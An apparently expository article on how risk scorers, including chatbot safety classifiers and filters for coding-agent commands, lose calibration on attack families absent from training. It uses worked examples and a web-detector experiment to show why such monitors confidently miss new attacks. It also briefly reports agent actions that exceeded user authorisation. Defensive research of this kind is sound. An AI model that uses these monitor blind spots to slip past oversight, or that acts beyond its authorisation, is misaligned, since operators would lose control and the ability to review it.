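# Calibration of AI risk scorers on attack families they were not trained on

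## Risk scores, attack families and review queues

A risk scorer is a model or a set of rules that reads a case (a web request, a message to a chatbot, a command an AI agent is about to run) and gives it a number for how likely or how serious an attack is. Security teams use this number for triage. Software closes most cases automatically, blocks or raises an alert on a few, and escalates others for closer review. Developers build scorers from attacks they know about, but attackers keep finding new methods. Does the number still mean anything for a kind of attack the developers had no examples of, and what happens to triage if it doesn't?

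If a website receives ten million requests a day, a large language model or a human analyst could examine any one of them in depth, but not all of them. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) describes the usual solution, which it calls two-tier triage. A fast scorer reads every request and closes it as harmless, raises an alert, or escalates it to a slow tier, which may be a bigger model or a person. If the fast tier escalates 5% of harmless traffic, the slow tier receives about half a million requests a day, and nearly all the rest go through based only on the fast scorer's score.

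The slow tier examines only what the fast tier forwards, so an attack that the fast tier closes is never reviewed again, and nothing in the pipeline records the mistake. If the fast tier forwards 60% of attacks, even a perfect slow tier catches only 60%. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured this cap in a harmless setting, with a lightweight detector of web page overlays placed in front of a better one. When the lightweight detector forwarded 47% of the pages, it left out 31% of the overlays.

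Chatbot companies use the same design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran theirs for a month on traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe, which is a classifier that uses the chatbot's internal activity as input and needs very little compute, scored every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of them to a second classifier. The full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal, so the probe escalated about 110 for each one the system would have refused.

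Anthropic also guards its coding agent, Claude Code, in two stages, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A fast filter, instructed to err toward blocking, allows or flags each risky command, and a slower stage reasons about only the flagged commands. On the company's own traffic, the slower stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the share let through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The slower stage could not have lowered this share, because it can release flagged commands but never sees the ones that the filter allowed. Some designers therefore make it harder to dismiss a flagged case. In one version of *HydroJEV* (2026), a screen for alarms in water networks, the fast model can close an alarm as harmless only when a second method agrees.

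### Scorers and the attacks they have not met

Makers of risk scorers differ in what they claim their scores mean. Cloudflare's *WAF attack score* rates web requests from 1 (almost certainly malicious) to 99 (likely clean), with separate scores for three kinds of attack. The company suggests first blocking requests that score 20 or below, then adjusting the cut-off to the customer's own traffic. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) makes a stronger claim, that the model's scores for harmful text and images represent the probability that content violates OpenAI's policies. For agents, *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each proposed tool call a risk score between 0 and 1, and two thresholds can turn that score into a decision to allow, escalate or block.

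An attack family is a group of attacks that share a method. Among web requests, one family is path traversal, in which the attacker puts "../" in a file name to reach files outside the permitted folder. Another is SQL injection, in which the attacker types database commands into a form field. For chatbots, a family might be harmful requests written in cipher, or role-play prompts that ask the model to speak as a character without rules. For agents, the best-known family is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. The boundaries between families are a matter of judgment, and a scorer may well recognise a "new" family that shares much of its wording with one it was trained on.

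Evaluators imitate a new attack by holding out a known family. They keep it out of the scorer's training data, the choice of thresholds, and the fitting of any recalibration map, a function fitted on labelled cases that turns raw scores into probabilities. Platt scaling, a common map, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters; temperature scaling multiplies all the log-odds by a single factor. A hold-out is a weaker test for a large pretrained model. Kisielewicz and colleagues point out that the evaluator can withhold a family from the map and the thresholds, but the model may have been trained on it during pretraining, and vendors do not fully document the pretraining data.

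The benign budget is the share of harmless traffic that an operator is prepared to escalate or flag. For a 5% budget, the operator scores a sample of harmless traffic and sets the threshold so that 5% of the sample scores above it. Choosing the budget is more a staffing decision than a statistical one, because it determines how much harmless traffic the slow tier has to examine. At ten million requests a day, lowering the budget from 5% to 0.1% reduces the slow tier's examinations from half a million to ten thousand.

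### Ranking and calibration on ten cases

Risk scores are judged on ranking and calibration, and a scorer can be good at one and bad at the other. Ranking is how well the scores place attacks above harmless cases, whatever the actual values. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the cases scored 0.2 should be attacks. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the formal definition, in which a predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v it outputs, the average outcome among the cases with that value is v.

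Here are ten invented cases, four of them attacks. (A prevalence of 40%, prevalence being the share of all cases that are attacks, is absurdly high for real traffic, but it keeps the sums short.)

| Case | Truth | Score | Halved score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack | 0.90 | 0.450 |
| 2 | harmless | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| 3 | attack | 0.70 | 0.350 |
| 4 | attack | 0.60 | 0.300 |
| 5 | harmless | 0.35 | 0.175 |
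| 6 | harmless | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 7 | attack | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| 8 | harmless | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 9 | harmless | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 10 | harmless | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of attack–harmless pairs in which the attack has the higher score. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 on average for a random one. Four attacks and six harmless cases make 24 pairs. Case 1 outscores all six harmless cases, cases 3 and 4 outscore five each, and case 7 outscores three. The attack has the higher score in 19 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.79.

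AUROC counts every pair equally, including pairs far down the queue that no reviewer will reach. Retrieval, or ranking at the top of the queue, is therefore measured separately, with precision and recall. Suppose reviewers have time for 10% of the cases, which here is one case. Precision is the share of reviewed cases that are attacks (1 of 1), and recall is the share of all attacks that are reviewed (1 of 4, or 0.25). On real traffic, a scorer can have a high AUROC and still have low recall. For example, if an attack outscores only 95% of harmless cases, reviewing the top 1% of the queue will miss it.

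The standard summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, cases are sorted into bins by score, and the average score in each bin is compared with the share of attacks there. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by bin size. With two bins split at 0.5, the upper four cases average 0.75 and three of the four are attacks, so the gap is zero. The lower six average 0.183 and one of the six is an attack (0.167), so the gap is 0.017. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.017, or about 0.01, which is very good. However, ECE depends on the choice of bins, and an average over all traffic can stay small while a rare family gets badly wrong scores. The Brier score uses no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and truth, with 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. Case 1 contributes 0.01, case 7 contributes 0.64, and the mean over all ten cases is 0.176.

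Halving every score keeps the cases in the same order, so AUROC, precision and recall do not change. But the average score falls to 0.205 while 40% of the cases are still attacks, and ECE rises to 0.195. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example with a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but using the model would then steer even a woman at extremely high risk away from the surgery she needs.

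The opposite failure is to give every case the same score, 0.4, equal to the prevalence.

| Measure | Original | Halved | Constant 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Precision in the top 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 on average |
| Recall in the top 10% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 on average |
| Brier score | 0.176 | 0.224 | 0.240 |
| ECE | 0.010 | 0.195 | 0 |
| Attacks above a 0.5 cut-off | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

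By ECE the constant is the best of the three scorers, and it is of no use to anyone. Nor is this a quirk of ECE: *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that always predicting the base rate beats honest prediction on the other established calibration measures too. The Brier score does better here, for a reason that a formula in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) makes plain:

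Brier score = variance of the labels − sharpness + lack of calibration

Sharpness is how much the attack rate varies from one score to another. A scorer that always outputs the overall attack rate is perfectly calibrated but has no sharpness, so its mean squared error equals the full variance of the labels, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A calibration error reported without a ranking measure is therefore almost no evidence that a scorer works.

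A recalibration map can undo the halving, but Platt and temperature scaling preserve order, so they cannot lift case 7 above case 2. Security teams worry most about confident misses, which are attacks that the scorer gives such a low probability that any sensible rule closes the case. Case 7 would be a confident miss if it had scored 0.02. Studies use different thresholds for the term; Kisielewicz and colleagues use 0.05.

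### Three ways for traffic to change

Write π for the prevalence, f₁(s) for the share of attacks that receive score s, and f₀(s) for the share of harmless cases that receive it. By Bayes' rule,

P(attack | s) = π f₁(s) / [π f₁(s) + (1 − π) f₀(s)]

and a calibrated scorer is one for which this equals s. Three quantities on the right can move after deployment. All such movements go by the name of distribution shift, but they do different damage.

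A new attack family changes f₁. The scorer's developers learned where SQL injection lands on the scale, and path traversal may land somewhere else.

f₀ changes when the harmless traffic changes. *CAShift* (2025), a benchmark for detecting attacks in cloud logs, calls this normality shift. It happens, for example, when a detector is run on logs from an application it was not trained on. The attacks may score exactly as before, but if the new harmless activity scores higher than the old, a threshold that used to escalate 5% of harmless activity can escalate far more and fill the review queue.

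The third quantity is π. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, illustrate it with a bank that uses a model to route customer messages and hands a message to a person whenever the model is less than 90% confident. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint, but after a service outage four in ten are. Only the mix has changed; the model and the messages of each kind are the same. AUROC stays the same because it does not depend on π, but the correct probability for every score changes, sometimes by a large factor. Kisielewicz and colleagues compute their probabilities as if attacks and harmless requests were equally common, and note that a probability of 0.9 computed this way becomes about 0.9% when one request in a thousand is an attack (odds of 9 to 1, multiplied by 1/999).

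Prevalence shift is the easiest of the three to correct, since an operator who knows the new prevalence can adjust the odds by multiplication. Iqbal and colleagues describe methods that estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled traffic. All of these methods assume that f₁ and f₀ have stayed the same, which is not true when a new attack family appears.

A real wave of attacks can change many things at once, so experimenters try to hold some of them constant. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) equalised prevalence, the share of traffic that is attacks, by drawing 50,000 attack flows and 50,000 harmless ones from each of two network datasets. Its stated reason is that precision and recall are both sensitive to prevalence. For a finished scorer with a fixed cut-off, only precision is, because recall is calculated from attacks alone. If a scorer escalates every attack and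 5% of harmless traffic, attacks make up 2% of what it escalates when one request in a thousand is an attack, and 17% when one in a hundred is.

### Decisions that use the value and decisions that use the order

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, distinguish decisions made independently from decisions that share a quota. The value of the score matters for independent decisions, but only the order of the scores matters when the rule is to act on the top K cases.

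A fixed cut-off depends on the score's value. At a cut-off of 0.5, the original scorer in the example catches three of four attacks, and the version with halved scores catches none. An analyst who sees "0.02" beside a request and moves on is also relying on the value, but can't tell whether that 0.02 is calibrated or whether the calibration map extrapolated it from other attack families.

A rule based on expected cost also depends on calibration. If a missed attack costs L and a needless review costs C, review has the lower expected cost when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/(C + L). Flores and colleagues show that this ratio is the best threshold for a calibrated model. If a miss costs five times as much as a needless review, the threshold is 1/6. With the original scores, seven cases go to review, including all four attacks, and the total cost is three needless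 reviews. With the halved scores, five cases go to review and the attack in case 7 is missed, so the total cost is two needless reviews plus one miss, equivalent to seven needless reviews.

Reviewing the top 1% of each day's queue uses only the order of the scores, so halving or squaring them all leaves the same cases on top. A benign budget also depends only on the order, provided the operator sets the threshold on scores from the same scorer and the harmless traffic stays similar. In practice, a budget threshold is a stored number computed on last month's traffic, and it becomes outdated when f₀ changes. Taking the top 1% each day keeps the workload constant, but a surge of unusual-looking harmless requests can push attacks out of the reviewed 1%.

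Published evaluations do not always include the measures needed for a decision. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences and found that the dominant metrics were AUROC and accuracy, which is measured at a single cut-off. Fewer than 15% of the papers reported the Brier score. Vendors' evaluations can have the same gap. OpenAI advertised its moderation scores as probabilities, but the evaluation table in its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports only AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, for each of its 13 categories. AUPRC measures ranking, so it would not change if every score were halved.

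## Why ranking can survive a new attack family while calibration fails

A new attack family can make a scorer's probabilities wrong without any change to the scorer itself. To fit a recalibration map, an operator needs labelled cases, and the labelled attacks all come from families that someone already knows about. Given plenty of such cases, the probability that a flexible map learns for score s is

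m(s) = π f₁(s) / [π f₁(s) + (1 − π) f₀(s)]

This is the earlier formula from Bayes' rule, except that π, f₁ and f₀ now describe the calibration data, where every attack is a known one. So the map gives the fraction of calibration cases with score s that were known attacks. Platt scaling also estimates m(s), but can only approximate it.

Suppose a new family replaces the known attacks while prevalence and harmless traffic stay as they were. Write g(s) for the share of the new family that receives score s. The correct probability is now

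q(s) = π g(s) / [π g(s) + (1 − π) f₀(s)]

but the map still outputs m(s). Convert both to odds, p/(1 − p), and divide one by the other. Prevalence and harmless traffic cancel:

odds of q(s) / odds of m(s) = g(s) / f₁(s)

The calibration map is therefore correct at a given score only if the new family produces that score exactly as often as the known attacks did. Ranking can survive without this match because the new family's AUROC depends only on g and f₀, the score distributions of the new family and of harmless traffic. Ranking still fails if those two distributions are the same, since AUROC then falls to 0.5 and no threshold can separate the new attacks from harmless traffic.

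### An example with three score bands

Take an invented scorer with three score bands, and equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases.

| Score band | Harmless cases | Known attacks | New family | Map's probability | Correct probability for the new family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 9% | 2% | 85% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| High | 1% | 97% | 5% | 0.99 | 0.83 |

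With equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks, π and 1 − π cancel. In the middle band, the map has learned a value of 2/(2 + 9) = 0.18, but the correct value for the new family is 85/(85 + 9) = 0.90.

The ranking degrades much less. In 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 of all attack–harmless pairs, a new attack in the middle band outscores a harmless case in the low band. New attacks in the high band outscore harmless cases in the two lower bands, which adds 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.050. Ties make up 0.167 of the pairs and count half, adding 0.083. These sum to an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.99 for the known attacks. The calibration error, with one bin per band, rises from 0 for the known attacks to 0.39 for the new ones.

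The effect on triage depends on the escalation rule. An operator who allows 10% of benign cases to be escalated can escalate the middle and high bands, which catches 90% of the new family. An operator who uses the same scores but acts only on probabilities above 0.5 escalates just the high band, which contains 97% of the known attacks and 5% of the new ones.

A scorer that separates known attacks from harmless requests better can be worse calibrated on the new family. If only 0.4% of known attacks fell in the middle band, the map would give that band a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 9) = 0.04. Kisielewicz and colleagues count an attack as a confident miss if its probability is below 0.05, so 95% of the new family would be confident misses (85% in the middle band and 10% in the low band). The new family's AUROC would still be 0.90. Kisielewicz and colleagues also found that, in detectors trained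 on known web attacks, many withheld attacks scored in a range that the map associated with harmless traffic, even when they outscored most harmless requests.

More labelled examples of the known families would not fix the map, because it is already exactly right for those families. Fitting another kind of map to the same bands would not help either, because the correct value for the middle band is 0.18 for one set of attacks and 0.90 for the other.

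### Correcting for prevalence

Bayes' rule in logarithms shows why a change in prevalence is easier to repair:

log-odds of attack at score s = log[π/(1 − π)] + log[f₁(s)/f₀(s)]

Prevalence appears only in the first term, which is the same for every score. If prevalence moves from π to π′, the operator adds the same constant, log[π′/(1 − π′)] − log[π/(1 − π)], to every score's log-odds. In the earlier example, a probability of 0.9 with equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks became about 0.9% at one attack in a thousand, so the log-odds go from 2.20 to 2.20 − 6.91 = −4.71.

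A new family instead changes the second term by log[g(s)/f₁(s)]. This change is +2.3 in the low band, +3.7 in the middle band and −3.0 in the high band, so no single constant can account for all three.

Estimating prevalence from unlabelled traffic can even push the scores the wrong way. One common estimator starts from the share of all traffic that scores above a cut-off. The operator expects 97% of attacks and 1% of harmless cases to score above a cut-off of 0.5. But when half the traffic is harmless and half is the new family, only 3% of all traffic scores above 0.5. Solving 0.97π + 0.01(1 − π) = 0.03 for the prevalence π gives about 2%, when the true figure is 50%. The operator then lowers the middle band from 0.18 to about 0.005, when it should be 0.90.

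Labelled cases from the new population help a good deal. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to fit the constant, choosing it so that the average corrected score equals the observed rate of events. If the operator in the example had labelled traffic containing the new family, the method would add about 3.0 to the log-odds and move the middle band from 0.18 to 0.81, close to the correct 0.90. But it requires labelled examples of the new family, and the same constant would badly overstate the middle band for the known attacks.

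### Why pooled calibration error can stay small

A team that measures calibration over all its traffic may not notice when a detector confidently misses attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) proves that, for prompt-injection detectors, m such misses among N cases add at most m/N to the pooled calibration error.

The proof needs only the definition of ECE. A bin holding n of the N cases contributes n/N times the gap between its average score and its share of attacks. But n times the average score is the sum of the scores, and n times the share of attacks is the number of attacks. So the bin's contribution equals

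|sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ) over the bin| / N

where pᵢ is a case's score and yᵢ is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. A missed attack puts the term pᵢ − 1 into one of these sums, and the size of that term is at most 1. By the triangle inequality, m missed attacks can raise the total by at most m/N.

Biswas pairs this with severity, the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is an attack's score. If every missed attack scores at most e, severity is at least 1 − e, regardless of the amount of harmless traffic. For example, 100 missed attacks scored at 0.01 among 100,000 cases add at most 0.001 to the calibration error, but their severity is 0.99.

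Attacks that a scorer confidently misses can also reduce the pooled calibration error. If a bin holds 9,900 harmless cases, all scored 0.01, its calibration gap is 0.01. Adding 100 attacks from a new family with the same score brings the gap to zero, because exactly 1% of the bin is now attacks. A rule that closes every case scored 0.01 would still let the whole family through.

Biswas therefore also computes the calibration error on attacks alone, which for one detector was 0.91, compared with a pooled figure of 0.06. Since every label is 1, this measure is the average of 1 − p over the attacks, and even a perfectly calibrated scorer can get a value above zero. The constant scorer from the ten-case example, which gives every case 0.4 and has an ECE of zero, would get 0.6. A high value means that attacks receive low probabilities, which a security team wants to know, but it does not by itself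 mean that those probabilities are wrong.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

If the probabilities cannot be trusted, a team might try conformal prediction, a set of methods that turn scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate, whether or not the scores are calibrated. For triage, the team sorts the scores of n past attacks that were not used in training. To close at most a share α of attacks, it sets k to α(n + 1), rounded down, and closes a case only if its score is below the k-th lowest attack score. With 199 past attacks and α = 5%, k is 10.

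*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short argument for this in a lemma about quantiles. The lemma assumes that the next attack is exchangeable with the past ones, which means that shuffling all 200 attacks would not change their joint probability distribution. Ignoring ties, the next attack's rank is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to 200. The rule closes the attack only if its rank is 10 or lower, so the chance of closing it is 10/200, or 5%.

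The 5% guarantee holds regardless of the scorer's quality, but a poor scorer creates more work because few harmless cases will score below the threshold. The guarantee is an average over attacks like those in the calibration sample, so it may not hold for each family separately.

A new family breaks the assumption because its members are not interchangeable with the calibration attacks. In the three-band example, the 5% threshold falls in the high band, so the rule closes the low and middle bands. These hold 3% of the known attacks, which is within the guarantee, but 95% of the new family. Kisielewicz and colleagues use a version with a second threshold, set on harmless traffic. With one detector, their rule was designed to close at most 5% of attacks but closed 65% of a withheld family.

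A benign budget relies on similar reasoning about harmless traffic. If future harmless requests are exchangeable with the sample used to set the threshold, the expected workload stays close to the budget whatever the attackers do. But the budget does not guarantee how many attacks will be escalated.

### Rare attacks and scarce labels

Even without a new attack family, a conformal guarantee can be very weak for attacks if the team sets one threshold for all cases together. Suppose the method's set of plausible labels is guaranteed to include the true one for at least 1 − α of all cases. Li and colleagues show that in the worst case every error falls on the rare class, so the guarantee for that class is only 1 − α/π, where π is the class's prevalence. With α = 10% and a prevalence of 22.8%, that is 56%. If only one case in a thousand is an attack, the result is below zero, so there is no guarantee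 for attacks. A rule could miss every attack and still be right about 99.9% of cases.

Li and colleagues tested this on 123 lung-cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. After a prevalence correction, a rule with a single threshold cut the share of patients sent for human review from 100% to 42.5%, but it also released 39% of the patients who died without review. Overall coverage, the share of patients whose true outcome was in the prediction set, fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, so the usual check of coverage would not have revealed the problem. The study used one small retrospective cohort, and the correction changed almost nothing with a second prediction model.

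Setting a separate threshold for each class avoids this problem, and recalibrating the scores with a map that preserves their order doesn't change the decisions. But this method needs enough labelled examples of the rare class. Li and colleagues show that at α = 10%, a class with eight or fewer calibration examples gets no usable threshold, so the rule cannot release anyone without review. By the same formula, α = 5% requires at least 19 examples and α = 1% at least 99. A team that has just found its first few samples of a new attack has too few to set a usable threshold. In the cancer data, separate thresholds cut the share of deaths released without review to 1.7%, mostly by sending 95.6% of patients to review.

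### What weighting can and cannot repair

Statisticians have extended conformal methods to some kinds of distribution shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new traffic. Tibshirani and colleagues do this for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each outcome for a given input does not. They weight each calibration case by the ratio of its input's density in the new data to its density in the old. In an experiment on aerofoil noise, ordinary prediction intervals designed for 90% coverage achieved 90.2% without shift and 82.2% after the mix of inputs changed. Weighting with the true density ratio brought coverage back to 90.8%, but the results varied more from trial to trial because the intervals depended heavily on a few cases with large weights.

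The method requires that the chance of each outcome given the input stays the same, that the team knows the density ratio or can estimate it well from unlabelled data, and that the old data covers every region where new data can fall. A new attack family may well meet the first requirement, since a request that reads the server's password file is an attack whether or not anyone has sent one before. The coverage requirement is harder to meet, because reweighting the SQL injections in a calibration set cannot supply path traversal examples that the set lacks.

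A different set of weights handles label shift, a change in prevalence alone. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that label shift damages both conformal coverage and calibration, and that reweighting can repair both when unlabelled data from the new population is available. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) sets out two conditions, that inputs within each class keep their distribution and that every class in the new data also occurs in the old. A new attack family breaks the first condition if the team treats all attacks as a single class, because the contents of that class have changed, and the second if each family is its own class, because the new one has no past examples.

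When weighting fails to correct calibration, a team can't tell from the failure alone which assumption was wrong. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibration for language models that grade other models' answers, tests the covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions as separate hypotheses. Weighting can also fail because the density ratio was badly estimated.

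*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) assumes no particular kind of shift. It fixes the weights in advance, for instance by giving recent cases more weight than old ones, and bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted average of how far the data are from exchangeable. The bound uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is most useful for slow drift, when last week's cases resemble tomorrow's. In the three-band example, the distance between the scores of the known attacks and those of the new family is 0.92, so the bound is close to 1 and guarantees almost no coverage. Coverage at the 5% threshold does fall by the most this distance permits, 92 points, from 95% to 3%.

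### When calibration does carry over

Not every shift ruins calibration. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove an exact condition for calibration to carry over under covariate shift. For every score, the inputs that receive it must have the same average true probability of being positive in the old and new data. Calibration then carries over, whether it was good or bad.

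Their example has a single input variable, centred at −0.5 in the old data and at +0.5 in the new. The score and the true probability both depend only on the variable's distance from zero, so each score corresponds to the same true probability in both datasets. An input that scores 0.75 has a true probability of 0.5 before and after the shift, so the scorer is equally wrong on both datasets.

If prevalence and harmless traffic are unchanged, Bayes' rule implies that a triage scorer stays calibrated on a new attack family exactly when g(s) = f₁(s) at every score, meaning that the new family's scores are distributed like those of the old ones. This can hold even if the new attacks look nothing like the old ones as text. A high AUROC does not guarantee that the two distributions match.

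Coarser scores sometimes come closer to meeting the condition. Merging the middle and high bands of the example gives one band that holds 10% of harmless cases, 99% of known attacks and 90% of the new family. The correct probabilities in that band are nearly equal, at 0.91 for known attacks and 0.90 for the new family. A cut-off at 0.5 now catches 90% of the new family instead of 5%, but it also flags 10% of harmless traffic instead of 1%. In the low band, the correct probabilities still differ, at 0.01 for known attacks and 0.10 for the new family. A team could not have known that merging would help without seeing the new family, although it could test merging on the families it already has.

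*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory on comparing a scorer's calibration across domains, such as hospitals. Suppose that among patients scored 0.9, 85% are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The scorer is probably relying on something that differs between hospitals. A scorer that is calibrated in each of several domains is also calibrated on any mixture of them. If each domain is an attack family mixed with harmless traffic, a security team's scorer that is calibrated on every known family stays calibrated when the mix of those families changes.

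Wald and colleagues need stronger assumptions to guarantee calibration in unseen domains. In their main theorem, some features are stable, meaning that they behave the same way in every domain, while d others are "spurious", meaning that their relation to the label varies. A linear classifier that is calibrated in more than 2d sufficiently varied domains must ignore the spurious features, and is then calibrated in every domain of that kind. Six known attack families would cover at most two spurious features. The theorem also assumes normally distributed features and unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues treat it more as motivation than as a justification for practice. Most importantly, it assumes that the stable features remain stable in new domains. A new attack family may be new precisely because it lacks the features that all earlier attacks shared.

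In their experiments on tissue images from a hospital absent from training, fine-tuning a standard model for calibration across the training hospitals raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.8%. Fitting a recalibration map to do well on the worst training hospital, without retraining the model, raised it to 71.2%. These accuracy gains show that calibration across known domains is a useful sign of robustness, but they do not show whether the probabilities were right at the new hospital.

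Multicalibration, which requires calibration on many overlapping groups at once, gives another partial guarantee. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a version for predicted quantiles. The guarantee extends to any new population that is a reweighting of the old one, if the weighting function is in the set the method trained against. The error bound loosens as the old data contain fewer examples like those in the new population. If the new traffic consists entirely of a group that made up 1% of the old traffic, the bound is 100 times looser, and for a group absent from the old traffic, there is no bound.

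### Experiments outside security

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was a large, early comparison of calibration methods on photographs with increasing blur, noise and other distortion. Temperature scaling gave low calibration error for small distortions and much higher error for large ones. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best as distortion increased, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Accuracy also fell, so these results are not an example of calibration failing while ranking stays intact.

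Their test on advertising clicks, which used 37 million examples, is closer to risk scoring because the outcome is yes or no. They simulated a shift in the data by randomly replacing a growing share of the categorical values. Under this shift, the temperature-scaled model had a worse Brier score than the same model without recalibration. Temperature scaling of a yes-or-no score cannot change the ranking, so it made only the probabilities worse.

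Later models are better calibrated, but the same problem recurs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested more recent image models and found that recalibration helped under mild shifts but could make calibration worse under severe ones. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts such as new scanners and new regions. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. For single models, the most effective fix was to add unrelated images to the calibration set, equal to about 10% of its size, when fitting the recalibration map. With that addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data.

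Two of the eight tasks are fairly similar to the problem of a new attack family, because their test images come from different subpopulations of the same classes. On these tasks, models trained with two techniques that discourage extreme predictions had half the calibration error of ordinary models before any recalibration. But better calibration on shifted data often came with worse calibration on familiar data, and in ensembles the unrelated images often worsened calibration on both.

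## Web attack detectors with one family withheld from training

Kisielewicz and colleagues ran the same kind of test on real detectors instead of the invented three-band scorer. They withheld each of seven web attack families from training in turn, then compared the detectors' scores on that family with their scores on the other six.

### Hiding attacks in real browsing traffic

The harmless requests came from open-appsec, a web firewall project whose members had browsed 692 real websites as customers would (signing up, searching, filling carts) and recorded about a million requests. Kisielewicz and colleagues removed duplicates and kept the 388,691 requests that had at most 1,000 characters and at least one parameter (a named value such as a search term).

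Kisielewicz and colleagues took their attacks from a public collection of payloads, the strings that do the harm, which open-appsec had packaged for testing firewalls. The project's test program sends every payload in the same bare request. A control classifier that received only each request's method, content type, host, path and parameter names, not the payload, separated these attacks from harmless traffic with an AUROC of 1.000. A detector trained on such data could therefore look perfect without having learned anything about attacks. To prevent this, they inserted each payload into a real request in place of one parameter's value. The same control then had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance.

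Three families had more than 1,000 test attacks each: path traversal, cross-site scripting (planting a script that runs in other people's browsers) and command execution (making the server run system commands). Most of the averages below cover these three. SQL injection, with 427 test attacks, and three smaller families served as case studies. One of the smaller families was Log4Shell, an attack made public in December 2021 that targets a widely used logging library.

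The study trained new versions of three supervised detectors each time it withheld a family. ModernBERT is a general-purpose text model with 149 million parameters, fine-tuned to tell attacks from harmless requests. Laya is a 421-million-parameter decision model, which answers a fixed question with a probability instead of text. The n-gram model is a logistic regression on short runs of characters.

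The other scorers were not trained on the study's attacks. Six were unmodified decision models, including a copy of Laya and two hosted models, Jev and Clef. These six and a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, assessed whether each request attempted to attack or abuse the application. The OWASP Core Rule Set, a free rule set for web firewalls, adds points for every suspicious pattern it matches. An anomaly baseline, trained only on harmless traffic, learned the usual length of each parameter's values and which characters they contain.

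### Calibration on held-out families

Kisielewicz and colleagues applied Platt scaling to every scorer's output, fitted on the known families with attacks and harmless requests weighted equally. Their calibration error is the root-mean-square gap between probability and observed frequency, which weights large gaps more heavily than ECE does. The last two columns show how much worse each scorer did on held-out families than on known ones, averaged over the three main families. A confident miss is again an attack given a probability below 0.05.

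| Scorer | AUROC, known | AUROC, held-out | Rise in calibration error | Rise in confident misses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.217 | 20.8 |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 0.995 | 0.906 | 0.180 | 29.0 |
| n-gram model | 0.987 | 0.829 | 0.190 | 20.7 |
| Jev | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.019 | 0.4 |
| Clef | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.026 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.008 | 0.3 |

ModernBERT comes closest to the pattern in the three-band example. Its AUROC stays high, but about a fifth of the held-out attacks drop to probabilities that any analyst would ignore. Its ranking also gets noticeably worse, because the fall in AUROC from 0.998 to 0.959 means that the share of attack–harmless pairs in the wrong order rises about twentyfold, from 0.2% to 4.1%.

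An operator who tested only on known attacks would probably have chosen ModernBERT. Before any recalibration, its ECE on known families was 0.01, compared with 0.08 for Jev. On held-out families, ModernBERT's ECE rose to 0.18 while Jev's stayed at 0.08.

The researchers set out their main comparisons in an unregistered internal plan before the first run, and added Clef and the fine-tuned Laya later. Sampling error is small for the supervised detectors. For example, the 95% interval for ModernBERT's rise in calibration error is 0.209 to 0.228. But that interval describes one training run on three particular families, and the choice of run and families matters more than the number of requests.

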